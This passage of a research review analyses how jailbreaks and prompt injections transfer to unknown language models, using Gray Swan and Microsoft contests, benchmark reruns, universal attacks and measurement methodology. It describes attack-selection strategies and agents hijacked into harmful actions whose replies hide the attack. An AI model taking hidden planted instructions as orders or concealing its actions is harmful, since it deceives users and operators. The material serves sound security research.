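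*Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested text injections against a released model called Laya and several versions fine-tuned from it. Across 45 attack conditions, success rates ranked in nearly the same order on Laya and on one fine-tuned version, with a correlation of 0.95. But average success over five kinds of injection was 55.8% on Laya and 31.2% on that version. It was 21.6% on a multilingual version and 2.7% on one whose fine-tuning included examples of injections. An attacker who practised on Laya would have known which attacks to try first but would have overestimated how often they would succeed, especially if the operator had trained the chatbot on such attacks.

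Heavy retraining can also create weaknesses that the base did not have. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) examined models trained on worked reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. For Llama 3.1 70B, this training raised the success rate of one kind of added attack text from 7.9% to 58.6%, but two other models became more resistant. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on mathematics raised its error rate on an ethics test with jailbreak prompts from 10.2% to 91.8%. That model had no safety training before the fine-tuning, and the test doesn't measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the figure isn't comparable with the others. An attacker who practises on the base won't find new weaknesses like these, but may still benefit if those weaknesses make the chatbot easier to jailbreak in general.

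Jailbreak images appear less likely than jailbreak text to keep working after a model is fine-tuned. According to *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), images that jailbreak a vision-language model often fail after full fine-tuning. To imitate fine-tuning, the paper's method randomly changes the base model's image encoder while making the image. When Tan and colleagues adapted this idea to text and combined it with GCG, average success was 25.2%, only slightly above the 21.9% for GCG alone.

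None of the 40 models in *One Leak Away* had a separate moderation model checking messages or answers. A filter for improbable wording, which catches much of GCG's gibberish, blocked none of PGP's successful attacks because PGP's text reads naturally. Reminding the model of its safety rules lowered average success only to 69.6%. A filter that judges the meaning of a request or an answer would be a harder test.

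## Red-teaming competitions with anonymised models

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attackers knew which model they were attacking. Some public red-teaming competitions, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, are an exception. The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which anyone can attack AI agents for prize money, and it hid the models' names in two well-documented ones. Participants knew the agent's task and their own goal in detail, and they could read the agent's replies and try again, so they were model-unknown attackers with trial messages rather than no-box attackers.

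### What the participants knew

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, each of which gave an agent a job, simulated tools and rules to follow. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to get it to disclose another patient's record. The models stayed anonymous throughout, according to Gray Swan (2025).

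*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. The agent was partway through a job for a user, such as checking email, and the participant wrote text that the agent would read next, such as part of a marketing message. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to hide what had happened.

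The contest website gave each participant a different set of made-up names for the models and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The model at the top of the list therefore varied from person to person, which helped spread the attacks across the models. Participants also couldn't easily share tips about a particular model, since each knew it by a different name.

Participants in the later contest knew much more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contest's success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

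Both contests let participants see the agents' replies as they worked. In the later one, they could read as many replies as they liked before submitting an attack for judging, and made about four attempts per submission. A Microsoft contest gave less feedback. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), a winner complained that they couldn't read the AI's response, since a real attacker "would test on their own accounts first". Microsoft replied that the contest showed attackers don't always need to see the output. But teams earned points by solving levels, so they presumably still learned whether an attack had worked.

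Participants may have worked out which models they were attacking even though the names were hidden. AdaptPrint can often identify a model from six messages, and many participants sent far more than that. Some may have recognised a model by its style.

Neither contest had a comparison group that was told the models' names. The results therefore show how well people can do without being told which model they are attacking, but not how much better they would have done with the name. Giving the names to a randomly chosen half of the participants would measure the difference.

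### The 2025 contest

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which Gray Swan counted 62,000 (3.4%) as successful. Every model failed repeatedly, and each failed at least once in every scenario. Zou, Lin and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%, but they measure it per user session, and a session presumably often included several attempts. The 12.7% rate therefore can't be compared directly with rates from the later contest, which are per attempt.

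Participants succeeded 27.1% of the time on average when they planted instructions in material the agent would read (prompt injection), compared with 5.7% when they messaged the agent directly. The direct attacks included both jailbreaks and attempts to make an agent break a rule that only its operator had set. Direct attempts to obtain prohibited content, such as malicious code or scams, were the closest to jailbreaks and succeeded 4.8% of the time.

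Some of these successes were scoring errors. In one scenario, the operator had forbidden the agent to speak French, and a participant got past the automatic judge by having the agent write "week-end" 100 times. Zou, Lin and colleagues found several cases like this and used a stricter judge when they selected attacks for further tests.

The researchers chose up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and tried them on 19 models. With one try, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they worked in nearly all scenarios on most models. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were among the 19 but had not been in the contest.

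These two models were held out, so this is good evidence that an attacker with a large enough stock of attacks can succeed against an unfamiliar model. However, the attacker in this test had about 107 attacks for each scenario, all written for that agent and goal. Someone attacking a shop's chatbot would have to adapt attacks written for other systems. Also, o4-mini was not entirely unfamiliar, because the contest had included a close relative, OpenAI's o3.

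Attacks transferred particularly well between some models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An attacker who could guess the developer would therefore have had some help choosing an attack. A talk on the contest, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports an overall transfer rate of 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

### Success rates in the later contest

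Participants in the later contest made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The requirement that the agent's reply hide the attack lowered these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the contest's conditions in only about half of those.

These averages combine scenarios with very different results. Excluding four pilot scenarios, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios but Opus 4.5 in only 13.

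Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts by strategy. Average success rates varied much less between strategies, from 1.6% to 4.3%, than between models. One strategy did well against OpenAI's models, Claude models and open-weight models, although other leading strategies differed between these groups. A participant could therefore have learned a good deal from the model's name about the chance of success, but less about which broad strategy to use. The name might still have helped with the exact wording of an attempt, which this comparison doesn't cover.

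The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers asked developers to turn off any filters that normally protect their models, so the rates are for unfiltered agents.

### Rerunning 2,679 successful attacks

To test how well attacks transferred between models, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on the 13 models in the contest and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before answering. Four of the 15 models can't read images, so those four received only 2,449 of the attacks.

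| Model | Success rate in the contest | Success rate in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not in the contest | 16% |
| Kimi K2 without reasoning | not in the contest | 35% |

The rerun rates are higher because every attack had already worked on at least one model. For models that were in the contest, the rates also include attacks that had worked on that same model.

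The rerun was closer to a no-box attack than the contest was, since nobody could adjust the text after seeing a reply. No participant had attacked Gemini 3 Pro, so its 16% is a reasonable estimate of how often an attack picked at random from this collection would work if sent once to a new model without filters. But the attacker would still need a text written for the right scenario, and the people who wrote these texts had learned from feedback on other models.

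Choosing the attacks more carefully would have helped a lot. The next table groups the attacks by source model, meaning a model on which the attack succeeded during the contest.

| Source model | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | about 50% or more | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% |
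| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. For many models, attacks that had already broken them worked about as often when repeated. Taken at face value, these rates mean an attacker with those 44 texts would gain little from knowing which of the other models was the target. An attacker with only the attacks on Qwen3 VL, however, would have good reason to find out whether the target was Opus.

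As in Bose and colleagues' game, preparing for the most resistant model helped, because the attacks that had worked on it were the best ones to use on the rest.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), slightly overstates the result when it says that attacks transferred from more robust models to less robust ones "but not the other way around". Sonnet 4.5 was easier to break than Opus 4.5 in the contest, yet more than a tenth of the attacks that worked on Sonnet also worked on Opus.

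### Why attacks on Opus might work elsewhere

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, and that many models share these weaknesses. They also suggest that attacks on more vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies that better-defended models resist.

The same asymmetry would appear even if all the attacks exploited a single weakness and differed only in strength. In an invented example, ten attacks have strengths from 1 to 10, and an attack works if its strength is greater than the model's resistance, which is 2 for a weak model and 8 for a strong one. Only the attacks with strengths 9 and 10 break the strong model, and 100% of them transfer to the weak one. Eight attacks break the weak model, but only two of them, or 25%, transfer to the strong one.

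The asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show that attacks on robust models exploit a different kind of weakness. The distinction may not matter much to an attacker who doesn't know the model, because if attacks differ only in strength, the strongest one is the best choice for every model. A difference only in strength would also fit Angell and colleagues' finding that an attack's strength on one open model helps predict its success on another.

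The choice of scenarios may also explain part of the difference. The attacks on Opus came only from scenarios in which someone had broken it, which is at most 17 of the 41, even counting all four pilot scenarios. These scenarios may have been easy to break on every model. The 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL must have come from at least 31 scenarios, because the researchers took no more than nine from each. So nobody had broken Opus in at least 14 of Qwen's scenarios. Comparing attacks on the two models within the same scenario would show how much of the difference comes from the attacks themselves.

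There were also only 44 attacks on Opus, so the margin of error on each transfer rate is about 12 to 15 percentage points, assuming the attacks are independent. They probably aren't, since participants often reused their own wording, so the true uncertainty is larger. The failure of Qwen's attacks on Opus is more certain because there were 276 of them.

Participants could also take an attack that had worked on one model and try it on the rest, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the transfer rates. They removed identical attacks only when these targeted the same model in the same scenario, so one text could count as an attack on several models. If a participant had developed a text on four weaker models before trying it on Opus, the rerun would count its success on those four as transfer from Opus.

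The 2025 contest may show a sign of this. Attacks that had broken o3 were among the most likely to work on other models, but the organisers added o3 late, when participants already had attacks that had worked elsewhere. Zou, Lin and colleagues note that the late start may have inflated the success rate on o3. It could also have made attacks on o3 look more transferable. The same asymmetry between robust and vulnerable models appeared in the earlier contest, but this doesn't fully confirm the later result, because participants could reuse attacks in both.

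Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the source model. Model outputs are partly random, and each attack got only one new try on each model. A transfer rate of 50% could therefore mean that half the attacks always work on the new model, or that all of them work half the time. An attacker with several tries would do much better in the second case, because repeating a failed attack would often succeed.

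However, luck does not seem to explain the successes on Opus. Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success, but successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when repeated, about the same rate as for some of the most vulnerable models.

Nobody attacked the two newly added models during the contest, so they avoid the problem of reuse. The attacks on Opus transferred well to them too, at 44% or more, even though Gemini 3 Pro resisted most of the collection. This supports choosing attacks that beat a very resistant model when the target is unknown. It doesn't settle whether the attacks worked because of their wording or because they came from easier scenarios.

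### Universal attacks found by participants

Some participants found attacks that worked on many models and in many scenarios with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues looked for these by grouping successful attacks with very similar wording. The largest group contained 63 successes across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models, all from one participant. Three of the other four groups also came from one participant each, and nine people contributed to the remaining group.

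One person broke nine models with essentially the same text, which is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't always need to know the model. Successes on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time participants discovered widely applicable texts. But the researchers grouped only successful attacks, so we can't tell from the 63 successes how often the same text failed. A participant who sent it hundreds of times could have had 63 successes even with a low success rate.

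Zou, Lin and colleagues give more complete figures for one universal attack from the 2025 contest. To use this attack, the attacker only has to insert the request into a fixed text.

| Model | Share of scenarios in which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% |
| Command-R | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% |

If a chatbot were equally likely to run any of these five models, someone who used this text once without knowing which model it was would succeed in about 44% of such scenarios. That is a high rate for so little effort, but the researchers chose this attack as an example that worked widely. All five models are also old by current standards, and Llama 3.3 70B was among the models most vulnerable to attacks developed on others.

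### Newer contests and current models

Gray Swan has continued to hold these contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, says that Gray Swan held rounds on prompt injection in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest in which people attack models inside the software that companies use to run them as working agents. This should come closer to a deployed system than the earlier contests did. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

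Old attacks now work much less often on the leading models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks from Gray Swan's prompt-injection contests succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. An attacker who only reused old attacks would therefore do badly against these models, whether or not they knew which one they were attacking.

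Part of this improvement may be specific to Gray Swan's attacks. Dziemian and colleagues shared successful attacks with the developers of the affected models, and Reflection AI used Gray Swan data in Beam's safety training.

Attackers who get feedback can still succeed against current models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios, with the protections outside the Gemini models turned off. It succeeded in 34 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, and in 99 against each of three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The attacker mostly tried to cause harmless actions, which the models had less reason to refuse, and these results aren't directly comparable with the contest figures.

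The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests new models with attacks drawn from Gray Swan's contests, reports recent figures for jailbreaks in the strict sense. In November 2026, the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

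## How to measure transfer to an unknown model

Researchers use "transfer rate" for several quantities, so two papers can report different rates for the same results. Some researchers also choose an attack after seeing how well it works on the target, or test it only on models closely related to the source model. Either practice can make the attack look more reliable against an unknown chatbot than it is.

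### Three rates from the same hundred attacks

Suppose that a researcher develops 100 attacks on a source model and sends each one once to a target model, with these invented results.

| | Works on the target | Fails on the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the source | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Fails on the source | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The success rate on the target is the share of all the attacks that work there, or 25%. The joint transfer rate is the share of all the attacks that work on both models, or 20%. The conditional transfer rate is the share that work on the target among those that worked on the source, which is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If $S$ means that an attack works on the source and $T$ that it works on the target, the conditional rate is

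$$\Pr(T\mid S)=\frac{\Pr(S\text{ and }T)}{\Pr(S)}=\frac{0.20}{0.50}=40\%$$

An attacker who sends the attacks untested should expect to succeed 25% of the time, while one who first tries them on the source and sends only those that worked should expect 40%. The joint rate doesn't measure either attacker's chance of success, because it also depends on how often the attacks worked on the source. It is more useful for checking whether two models share a weakness, and *One Leak Away* used it this way in its fine-tuning experiments.

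Of the attacks that failed on the source, 10% worked on the target. The gap between 40% and 10% measures how much the attacker learns from practising on this source. If the attacker learned nothing, both figures would be 25%.

A conditional rate can also be based on very few attacks. If only two attacks work on the source and both work on the target, the rate is 100%, so researchers should publish the counts as well.

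### Plain requests and equal numbers of tries

A target may answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak. If the target in the example answers 15 of the 100 plain requests, the attacks added 10 percentage points, not 25.

A high baseline may also mean that the requests aren't very harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests from an earlier study, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. Ten of the requests were about political activities and were supposed to break OpenAI's rules. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of these ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

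The baseline should get as many tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that made its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent success could have come from repetition.

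They also found a paper that compared a new attack's 89% with 31% for GCG, although the new attack had 392 tries per request and GCG had one. With 392 independent tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 98\%$$

As in the competition reruns, researchers can't tell from the one-try rate alone how much repetition would help. Ten tries still give 20% if a model always answers the same 20% of requests and only those, but they give 89% if it answers every request 20% of the time. Researchers should fix the number of tries in advance, report the one-try rate as well, and repeat the runs to see how much the results vary.

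Real results fall between these extremes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, guidance that the US agency CAISI updated in December 2025, reports that the average success rate of prompt injections on five tasks rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every task had an independent 57% chance on each try, 25 tries would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

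### Keeping the target out of the attack

To imitate an attacker who gets no feedback, researchers have to finalize the attack before anyone chooses the target. If they have several attacks, they also have to set the rule for choosing among them beforehand. Nurlanov and colleagues did not do this, because their headline results use the best set of source models for each target.

Information about the target can also leak into the test. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that attacks on image classifiers often relied on knowing the target's training dataset or its number of classes, even though their creators claimed to assume no such knowledge. This inflated the transfer rates. A researcher testing chatbots could make a similar mistake by choosing a source model that splits text into tokens the same way as the target,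 or by dropping requests that the target always refuses.

A frozen attack can still be strong if the attacker refines it beforehand. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) considers an attacker who plants an instruction in material that someone's personal AI agent will read. The attacker can deliver the instruction only once, never sees the agent's reaction and doesn't know which model it runs, but can build a similar agent and improve the text on it for as long as they like. A fair test would let attackers do the same before freezing their attacks.

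Models released after the freeze are especially good targets, because nobody could have used them to develop the attack. But the researchers should keep the attack private until the test is over, so that the new model's developer can't block it first.

### Choosing the models

A test of transfer to an unfamiliar model should use an attack developed without any model from the same family. If an attacker practises on one Qwen model and succeeds on another, that shows little about whether the attack would work on Claude. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, transfer between highly similar models was never weak, so successes on several similar models are only partly independent evidence.

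A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence related models provide. If a researcher tests $n$ models and the results on any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the average is about as precise as an average over this many independent models:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ten models, the effective number is 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5 and 5.3 if it is 0.1. A simple precaution is to average the results within each model family first and then across families.

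Helm and colleagues offer a more systematic way to choose models, using a map they built from the models' answers. They propose picking a few models that minimise the total distance from every model on the map to its nearest chosen one. They designed this to make safety evaluation and the tuning of defences cheaper, but it would also help researchers avoid a sample of near-copies.

An operator knows its own model but not which source model an attacker will practise on. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that nobody can test every possible source. They recommend testing with more than two source models, preferably at least five, including some that are similar to the target and some that are not.

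Their advice is for image networks, and they did not derive it from an experiment. They measure similarity by centered kernel alignment and suggest treating scores above about 0.55 as high and below about 0.35 as low. Those thresholds would not suit language models, since Gupta and colleagues found scores as high as 0.99 between unrelated language models. The advice still makes sense, because an operator who tests only attacks from similar models may miss a weakness that attacks from a dissimilar model would reveal.

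### Checking the judge

A judge model that makes different mistakes on different targets can create a difference in transfer that isn't there. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the measured rate will on average be

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

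In their example, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of the answers correctly on both. The measured success rates are 60% on the first system and 46% on the second. This happens if the judge has $t=90\%$ and $f=30\%$ on the first but $t=76\%$ and $f=16\%$ on the second.

False positives matter most on resistant models. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge has $t=90\%$ and $f=3\%$, the measured rate is 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each target, including some the judge counted as failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) verified all its attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

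### The SoK benchmark

The May 2026 benchmark in *SoK* is one of the broadest recent tests of transfer. It includes 13 attack methods and 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. For the transfer test, the researchers made prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and sent them to three targets (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B).

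| Kind of attack | Methods, with average success on the targets |
|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's word probabilities | LLM-Adaptive 43.4% |
| Persuasion or disguise designed by people | PAP 35.8%, ReNeLLM 32.3%, CodeAttacker 18.0%, DrAttack 11.4% |
| Conversation over several turns | ActorBreaker 30.6% |
| Prompts written or revised by another language model | AutoDAN-Turbo 30.0%, PAIR 28.4% |
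| Small changes to the text | Flip 22.9%, BON 4.1% |
| Less common languages or ciphers | Multijail 19.2%, CipherChat 3.7% |
| Altered versions of ready-made prompts | GPTFuzzer 7.8% |

*SoK* calls these figures cross-model transferability. They are success rates on the target, not conditional transfer rates, because they include prompts that failed on the source. The benchmark also reports a transfer ratio, which is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. In the example of 100 attacks, that ratio would be 25% divided by 50%, or 0.5, while the conditional rate was 40%.

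The ratio can be very high for an attack that seldom works. DrAttack had the highest average ratio, 2.62, but it succeeded on the targets only 11.4% of the time. *SoK* suggests that ratios above 1 arise when the source is safer than the target, so that a prompt too weak for the source still works on the target. This is plausible, but dividing by a very small success rate on the source also inflates the ratio. In the benchmark's main tests, DrAttack succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so with that model as the source, even a modest success rate on a target would produce a high ratio.

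The design is strong because it compares many kinds of attack on the same requests and develops the prompts on one model before trying them on another. The researchers mainly used GPT-4o as the judge, with Llama Guard as a check, and had people settle disagreements.

It has several weaknesses as a test of transfer to an unknown model, though. Two of the three targets belong to the same families as source models, and the published averages combine them with Gemma, the only unfamiliar family. All three are open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they poorly represent the large closed models behind many chatbots. *SoK* doesn't report how often plain requests succeed on these targets, so it is unclear how much of the 43.4% is due to the attack.

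The 43.4% is also the best of 13 results, and an attacker could not have known in advance which would be best. Going by average success on the four source models in the main tests, an attacker would have chosen ReNeLLM (78.5%) over LLM-Adaptive (74.3%) and succeeded on the targets about 32% of the time. But the averages include prompts made on sources where an attack hardly worked, and a sensible attacker might have discarded those.

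The attacks also had very different budgets. On Llama-3-8B, LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens on average, 500 times as many as CodeAttacker. The benchmark compares the methods as their designers intended them to be used, so it doesn't show which would do best with equal resources.

*SoK* also found that results could depend heavily on the requests. The researchers wrote a second set of requests, which had little in common with HarmBench, to check whether newer models resisted HarmBench only because they had seen it in training. Newer models still did better on average, which *SoK* takes as evidence that most of the improvement is real. But on Qwen2.5-Max, LLM-Adaptive's success rate was 0% with HarmBench and 74% with the new set, and ReNeLLM's was 0% and 66%. A test of transfer should therefore hold out requests as well as models.

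### The average and the worst case

In its main tests, *SoK* ran all 13 methods directly against ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Many of the methods could adjust to the target, so these results don't measure transfer, but they show how much depends on the way researchers summarise results across several models.

| Method | Average over ten models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 0% | 91% |
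| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 25% | 79.5% |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 0% | 99% |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 28% | 80% |

ReNeLLM is the best choice for an attacker who thinks all ten models are equally likely. CodeAttacker has the highest minimum of the 13 attacks, so it suits an attacker who wants the best guarantee whichever model answers.

An operator needs to know a different worst case, which is the success rate of the most effective attack on its own model. An average over attacks can hide that rate. On OpenAI's o1-mini, the 13 methods succeeded 17% of the time on average, but ReNeLLM succeeded 68.5% of the time.

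To estimate harm across the market, a regulator needs an average weighted by how much people use each chatbot. For a regulator setting a minimum standard, the worst case is the most vulnerable chatbot, but for an attacker it is the most resistant one. Anyone who reports only "worst-case transfer" should therefore specify which of the two they mean.

*SoK* also measures how evenly an attack's success is spread across models. If the attack's success rates on $N$ models are $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$, its concentration index is

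$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_N}\right)^2$$

Dividing 1 by the index gives roughly the number of models on which the attack works. LLM-Adaptive's index is 0.16, which gives about six. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. But an attack that succeeded 2% of the time on every model would have the lowest possible index, so the index means little without the average success rate.

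These tests also give a rough estimate of how much knowing the model's name helps an attacker, using the formula for the value of knowledge. If the ten models are equally likely, an attacker who knows the model and picks the best method for it succeeds 86% of the time. One who always uses ReNeLLM succeeds 66% of the time, about 19 points less before rounding. The difference depends on the requests. On the nine models that *SoK* also tested with its second set, it was 17 points with HarmBench and only 9 with the new requests. The estimate also assumes that the informed attacker has already seen these results, so it overstates how much the name would help in practice.

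### Bare models and deployed systems

The attack that works best on a bare model may be a poor choice for a chatbot with a filter. *SoK* tested Llama-3-8B with and without Llama Guard and reported how much the filter reduced each attack's success. Those reductions imply the following success rates.

| Method | Bare model | With Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 97% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 66% | 48% |
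| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40% | 40% |
| PAIR | 37% | 37% |

The filter stopped the strongest attack and had no effect on two weaker ones. A researcher who had tested only the bare model would have recommended an attack that the filter blocks. Testing only the whole system leaves the cause of a failure unclear, so researchers should test both the bare model and the whole system where they can.

The system's task also varies. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed prompt injections against an agent handling email, calendars and files, then tried them on agents for travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacks also worked on those agents, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know the system's details either. But all the agents ran the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this was transfer between tasks, not between models.

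### Testing what the name is worth

The most direct way to measure what attackers lose by not knowing the model is to have the same attackers try twice, once told its name and once not. The closest published experiment, in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), changed only the wording of the attack. The researchers planted an instruction in material that an AI agent running GPT-4o would read, and varied the model name that the instruction addressed. A later paper, *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), repeated the comparison with banking tasks.

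| How the text addressed the model | *AgentDojo* | Banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "the model" | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| The right name | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| The wrong name | 23.7% | 11.1% |

The right name made almost no difference. *AgentDojo* had 629 test cases, so a gap of one percentage point could easily be chance. The 22-point drop for a wrong name could not easily be chance, but the drop was much smaller on the banking tasks. An attacker who isn't sure of the name can avoid the risk by leaving it out.

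This experiment doesn't measure the full value of knowing the model, because nobody used the model's name to choose or develop a better attack. *PolicySniff* (2026), which infers an agent's approval rules from its use of shared hardware, notes that the result applies only to the names and prompts tested. *PolicySniff* says that measuring how much the information it infers helps an attacker would require running the same attack procedure with and without that information on the same deployments.

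To measure how much knowing a model's name helps attackers, researchers could tell it to a randomly chosen half of them, which the red-teaming competitions did not do. Both halves would get the same chatbots, time, money and number of messages. If attackers can send trial messages, any they use to identify the model should count towards the limit. Researchers could then repeat the test without trial messages, since the name probably helps more when attackers have no other information. They could also give a third group a wrong name to measure how much a bad guess reduces attackers' success.

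The test would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of attackers who succeed. Counting every message as a separate result would exaggerate the evidence, because one skilled person can send hundreds.

Automated attackers would reduce the work this takes. The attacker in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) is given the name of the system it is attacking and uses the system's responses to improve later attempts. Researchers could rerun a similar attacker with the model's name removed and everything else unchanged.

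Similar tests already measure how much knowing about a defence helps an attacker. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time without the user's real request and looks for actions the agent takes both times. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% with exact details of how it worked.

*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) compares three attackers. The first doesn't know that a filter checks the model's confidence, the second does, and the third can also query the model and search for better text. Because the third attacker has more access and puts in more effort, as well as having the knowledge, a higher success rate for that attacker wouldn't show how much the knowledge alone helped.

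### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests with fixed attacks seriously understate risk, because real attackers change their approach when something fails. They attacked 12 published defences with methods that could adapt to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences help a model distinguish the user's request from planted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

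CAISI's experiment supports the same conclusion. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best new attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. CAISI measured this on tasks the attackers had not used during development, so the result wasn't just due to fitting the attack to those tasks. However, the attackers knew the model, could study its replies and put in considerable effort, so the 70-point increase can't be attributed to any one of these factors alone.

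The objection to relying on adaptive tests is that some attackers can't adapt. Someone who hides an instruction in a document and never sees the result can't run the search that Nasr and colleagues ran. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. The success rates they report are therefore poor estimates of the risk from a no-box attacker.

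Fixed tests can still underestimate that attacker if their set of attacks is small or out of date, because they could easily miss the attacks that work on a particular target. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models under the same conditions. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models.

People may also find attacks that programs miss. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A no-box attacker could be as inventive as those participants but would have to develop attacks on a different model.

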